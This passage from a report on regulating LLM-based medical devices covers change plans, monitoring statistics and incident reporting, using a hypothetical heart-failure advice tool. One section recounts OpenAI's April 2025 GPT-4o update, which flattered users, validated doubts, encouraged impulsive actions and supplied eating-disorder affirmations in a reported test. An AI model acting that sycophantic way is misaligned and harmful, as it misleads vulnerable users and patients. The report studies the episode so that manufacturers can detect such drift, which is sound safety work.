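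The manufacturer can shorten the European gap by agreeing on the tests and a review date with the notified body before the developer announces that it is retiring a model. It could reuse most of the tests from its American plan, but it would need to add evidence for AI Act duties that FDA does not assess, such as logging. A company with downloaded weights could avoid the gap by keeping 4.1 in use until the notified body finished its review.

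A change the developer makes without notice is harder to handle, because EU rules also assume that the manufacturer reports a planned change before making it. If the hosted model changed overnight, European patients would be using a device that the notified body had not assessed. As in the United States, the manufacturer should switch to the questionnaire, then contact the notified body before restoring the chat.

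### The United Kingdom and international principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has favoured change plans for several years. Its 2022 roadmap for software and AI included work on adaptive devices, called Project Ship of Theseus. In October 2023, the MHRA, FDA and Health Canada published five joint principles for change plans covering devices that use machine learning. A plan should be limited to specific changes, reflect their risks, rest on evidence, be transparent to users and cover the device's whole life cycle. A plan to accept "any later model from any developer" would not be specific enough, while one limited to the next version in the same product line might be. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators align their rules, has since adopted the idea in its own guideline, according to RAPS. These principles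 may help a manufacturer write one plan for several countries, but each regulator or notified body still has to accept it. The EU reform also affects the UK because the MDR applies in Northern Ireland, where a change of base model needs to follow the EU steps even if the MHRA adopts a faster route for Great Britain.

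## Monitoring the device when the base model can change

American and European approval procedures assume that the manufacturer knows when its device changes. If another company hosts the base model, the manufacturer may learn of a change only from the advice the device gives patients. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an unusually well-documented example of such a change, because the company published an account of what its tests found and missed.

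### The GPT-4o update

By early May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely than others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from agreeing too readily, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

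OpenAI checked the model in four ways before release:

| Check | What OpenAI looked for or found | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good results in maths, coding, chat and personality | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm caused by malicious users | The fault affected ordinary users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model | People can like a model that agrees with them |
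| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and gave more weight to the other results |

Once released, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

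OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. A device manufacturer that had relied on the published rules to know how the model behaved would have been wrong about its behavior that week.

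Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if its metrics were good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned to let some volunteers try certain models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The announcements are probably the most useful of these changes for a device manufacturer, but a notice on the day of the update leaves no time to test first.

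### A device on GPT-4o that week

OpenAI made the update in ChatGPT, and software companies usually reach its models through a separate programming interface. There they could choose a dated version of GPT-4o, which stayed the same, or the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which followed the version in ChatGPT. If the heart-failure tool had used the second name, its week would probably have looked like this:

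| April 2025 | What OpenAI did | What would have happened to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | Released the update without drawing attention to it | It starts to accept more of patients' explanations for weight gain |
| Saturday 26 to Sunday 27 | Watched how people used the model and what they said about it | It goes on giving the new advice over the weekend |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the problem | It gets no benefit, because it sends the model its own instructions |
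| Monday 28 to Tuesday 29 | Restored the earlier version, which took about 24 hours | It changes back, again without a decision by the manufacturer |

A nightly test could have caught the change by Friday, but only if it included patients who argue. A test of ordinary cases might have looked fine, as OpenAI's own tests did.

Version pinning would have kept the tool on its dated version, and its patients would have noticed nothing. The manufacturer would still have had a reason to repeat its tests for deference, because the company that trained the base model had just admitted that it did not check for this fault before a release.

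### Earlier evidence of silent changes

Researchers had warned about unannounced changes before. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They first reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. But every number in that test was prime, so a model that leaned towards answering "not prime" would get almost all of them wrong. When they added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A heart-failure test in which every patient needs to call the clinic would exaggerate changes in the same way, and a tool that told everyone to call would get a perfect score.

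*Model Equality Testing* (2024), a later study by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, examined whether hosting companies deliver the model they name. It compared the outputs of 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models with those of the original weights, and 11 of the copies differed by more than chance would explain. The difference could come from a cheaper, compressed version of the weights or from a setting in the serving software. Both studies are old for this field, so they are better evidence that such changes happen than of how often suppliers make them today.

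### The monitoring methods FDA lists

In its August 2026 discussion paper, FDA described three components of a monitoring programme, which Crowell & Moring summarise.

The manufacturer could periodically rerun its benchmarks and compare the results with thresholds it set before release. Because the test cases stay the same, a drop in the score suggests a change in the device rather than in its patients. The tests can run every night at little cost, but they detect only the faults that the test cases cover.

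Clinicians could also review a sample of real conversations. They may notice an error nobody expected, such as the tool reassuring patients by citing last week's gain. In 2024, members of FDA's advisory committee suggested regular transcript reviews and a central database of errors, RAPS reported. The main drawback is the time this takes clinicians. Innolitics reports that FDA asks in Question 20 whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. The firm would have people label perhaps 1,000 out of 10,000 records, then use those labels to prepare a language model to judge the rest. This could work for familiar errors, but it would be more likely to miss new ones.

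The third component, drift detection, checks for a gradual decline in performance, which may come from a change in the patients, in the data the device receives or in a component such as the base model. For the heart-failure tool, the best signal is probably how often the override rule has to correct the model's advice. The validation plan assumes that 300 of 16,800 conversations involve a real two-kilo gain, and that the patient explains it away in 60 of those. With 10,000 daily users, that makes about 180 gains and 36 explanations a day. If the model wrongly accepts 6% of the explanations, the rule corrects the model about twice a day. If a new model accepts half of them, the corrections rise to about 18 a day, and the manufacturer can see the increase the next morning without anyone reading a transcript.

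The count can rise even if the model hasn't changed. For example, more patients may report eating salty food after a holiday. The manufacturer can check whether the model changed by rerunning its fixed test cases, which a holiday would not affect.

Patients' ratings would be a poor signal. In OpenAI's trial, users liked the more agreeable model, and a heart patient who hears that she can carry on as usual may well rate the tool highly.

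### How many conversations to review

Suppose the tool gave correct advice in 95% of conversations before release, and the manufacturer wants to notice if the rate falls to 90%. Each month a nurse checks a random sample. The manufacturer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 90%, which statisticians call 80% power. It is looking only for a decline, so it uses a one-sided test. The number of conversations it needs is approximately:

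n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

At 95% accuracy, 150 conversations contain 7.5 wrong answers on average, and at 90% they contain 15. The formula sets the alarm at 12 errors. Because errors come in whole numbers, the actual chances differ slightly from the targets. An alarm at 12 has a 7% chance of a false alarm in each sample, or nearly one a year with monthly samples, and an 83% chance of detecting the fall to 90%. Setting the alarm at 13 lowers these chances to 4% and 75%.

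This is a reasonable amount of work for one nurse, and it protects against a general decline but hardly at all against a rare disposition. Suppose a new base model introduced the deference to a patient's sister described earlier, and this caused one wrong answer in every 2,000 conversations. The tool's accuracy would fall from 95% to 94.95%. A sample of 150 has a 7% chance of containing even one of these errors, and one extra error would rarely set off the alarm. To detect this drop in overall accuracy with the same error limits, the nurse would have to check about 1.2 million conversations.

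Directed tests need far fewer cases. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 6% of patients' explanations when the override rule is off. In 14 independent test conversations with such explanations, an alarm set at three errors would go off by chance about 5% of the time and catch a rise to 30% about 84% of the time. The manufacturer could run these tests every night. It should also have the nurse spend part of the month on riskier conversations, such as those where a patient typed her weight because her scales were offline.

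### Accepting more uncertainty before release

FDA asks in the discussion paper whether it could accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely after release. The manufacturer could then reach the market with a smaller study.

Innolitics, which advises device companies and would gain from the change, has proposed this trade to FDA since 2024 and makes the fullest case for it. A premarket study tests one model version on one group of patients, months before launch, and the manufacturer has to pay for it before earning any revenue. Monitoring continues after the base model changes and can find failures that nobody predicted.

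The idea has some precedent. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that a monitoring plan can already serve as a risk control in a premarket submission. On FDA Law Blog, Lenz writes that earlier FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks also allowed postmarket data to answer remaining questions about effectiveness, but that in her firm's experience, FDA has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She adds that the postmarket ideas may require new legal powers.

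The GPT-4o update supports both sides. Within three days, real use exposed a fault that four kinds of test had missed. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, 50,000 times the heart-failure tool's 10,000 users. A device with so few users would produce far less evidence in three days, and its patients could be harmed while the manufacturer waited for more evidence.

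Replacing some testing before release with monitoring afterward seems reasonable for errors that are fairly common, show up quickly and do little lasting harm. The manufacturer might release the tool with limited data on how well it understands one regional dialect, then review those conversations closely. But the manufacturer has no good reason to put off testing for deference to patients, because those tests cost little before release and monitoring would find the fault only after the tool had given patients the wrong advice.

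### Whether existing controls are enough

Industry and hospital groups had already stated their positions when FDA asked in 2025 how to measure AI devices in real use. AdvaMed opposed new postmarket frameworks for AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association pointed out that the quality system rules already require manufacturers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and deal with products that do not meet requirements. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, said manufacturers already study device logs and complaints.

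These controls would let a careful manufacturer do everything described above. But they don't specify what to measure or how often, and complaints would miss most of the patients whom the tool wrongly reassures. MedTech Dive reported that the association also told FDA that locked models may not need postmarket monitoring. That position is hard to defend for a hosted model. Each version of GPT-4o could count as locked, because OpenAI retrained and replaced the model deliberately, but the model's behaviour still changed over a weekend.

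The AHA wanted standards for vendors that would include performance measures, thresholds for further evaluation and a duty to keep users informed. Monitoring would range from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk. The AHA argued that hospitals often cannot see enough of a model to find its flaws, and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to try. The argument is even stronger for the heart-failure tool, because patients use it at home and the hospital may never see the conversation.

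Patients asked for different measurements. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient advocacy group, told FDA that standard measures rarely record the extra visits, extra tests and confusion that a faulty AI device can cause. Dan Noyes, who lives with a chronic condition, asked that patients be told when a model is updated.

### Incident reports and shared failures

#### United States

A manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. Wrong advice to a patient with a real gain could therefore be reportable even if she was not harmed. The usual 30-day deadline shortens to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. A correction made to reduce a health risk generally needs its own report within ten working days.

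FDA publishes many of these reports in its MAUDE database. The AHA complains that the reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but none for details specific to AI. It suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and differences between the training data and the patients. Neither field would identify the base model. A manufacturer can name the model in its written description of the event, but FDA could not easily search for every report that involved it.

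#### European Union

Under the MDR, manufacturers must collect and analyse data on their devices throughout their lifetime. For a Class IIb device, they must summarise the results in a safety report at least once a year. Near misses can count as serious incidents here too, because the definition includes events that might have led to death or serious deterioration in health. The reporting deadline is shortened to two days if there is a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. The monthly sample of 150 conversations could provide evidence of such an increase.

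The AI Act will add a requirement for a monitoring plan for high-risk systems, and this should apply to medical devices from August 2028. To avoid double reporting, the Act requires a separate AI incident report for a device only when there is a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. For example, if the tool sent homeless patients to hospital without a clinical reason, the manufacturer might have to report discrimination under the AI Act even if nobody's health suffered.

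#### Whether the news travels

Incident reports do not automatically reach the model developer in either market. The manufacturer has to contact the developer, whose duty to respond depends mostly on their contract. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents involving those models to the AI Office, but they can report only the incidents they hear about. The Code of Practice asks its signatories to tell downstream companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

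Other manufacturers using the same base model are even less likely to hear about a problem. Suppose five tools for different diseases run on version 4.2 of the model, and each has one unexplained hospital admission a month. Each manufacturer could attribute its own case to chance, though the five tools would have 60 a year between them. A central error database like the one FDA's advisers suggested could reveal the pattern if every report included the base model and its version. FDA's proposed master file could also help, because the agency would know which device submissions had cited the same file and could warn those manufacturers.

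### When an alarm sounds at the heart-failure tool

Suppose the override rule corrected the model twice on Monday and 18 times on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning, the manufacturer should take these steps:

1. Switch every patient to the fixed questionnaire within the hour, before anyone knows the cause. A false alarm then costs patients a morning's chat.
2. Save the evidence, including each patient's message, the model's original advice, the advice after the override rule and the version name that the developer's server returned.
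3. Run the fixed test cases again. If those results are worse too, the model, the developer's filters or the serving software has probably changed. If they are not, check the manufacturer's own latest release and what patients have been writing.
4. Find the patients at risk. The rule protected those with connected scales, so a nurse should phone everyone who typed in a two-kilo gain since the last clean test and was told to carry on. If scales are offline in one conversation in ten, that is about two people for each day of the fault.
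5. Send the developer the failing cases without patient details. Ask what changed, whether the earlier version is still available and whether the developer will warn its other customers.
6. Decide which reports are due, and start the deadlines from the day the manufacturer learned of the problem. Tell the notified body as well.
7. Turn the chat back on only after the tool passes its full set of tests on a known version and the manufacturer has any permission it needs for that version. Add new cases based on what the patients wrote on Tuesday.
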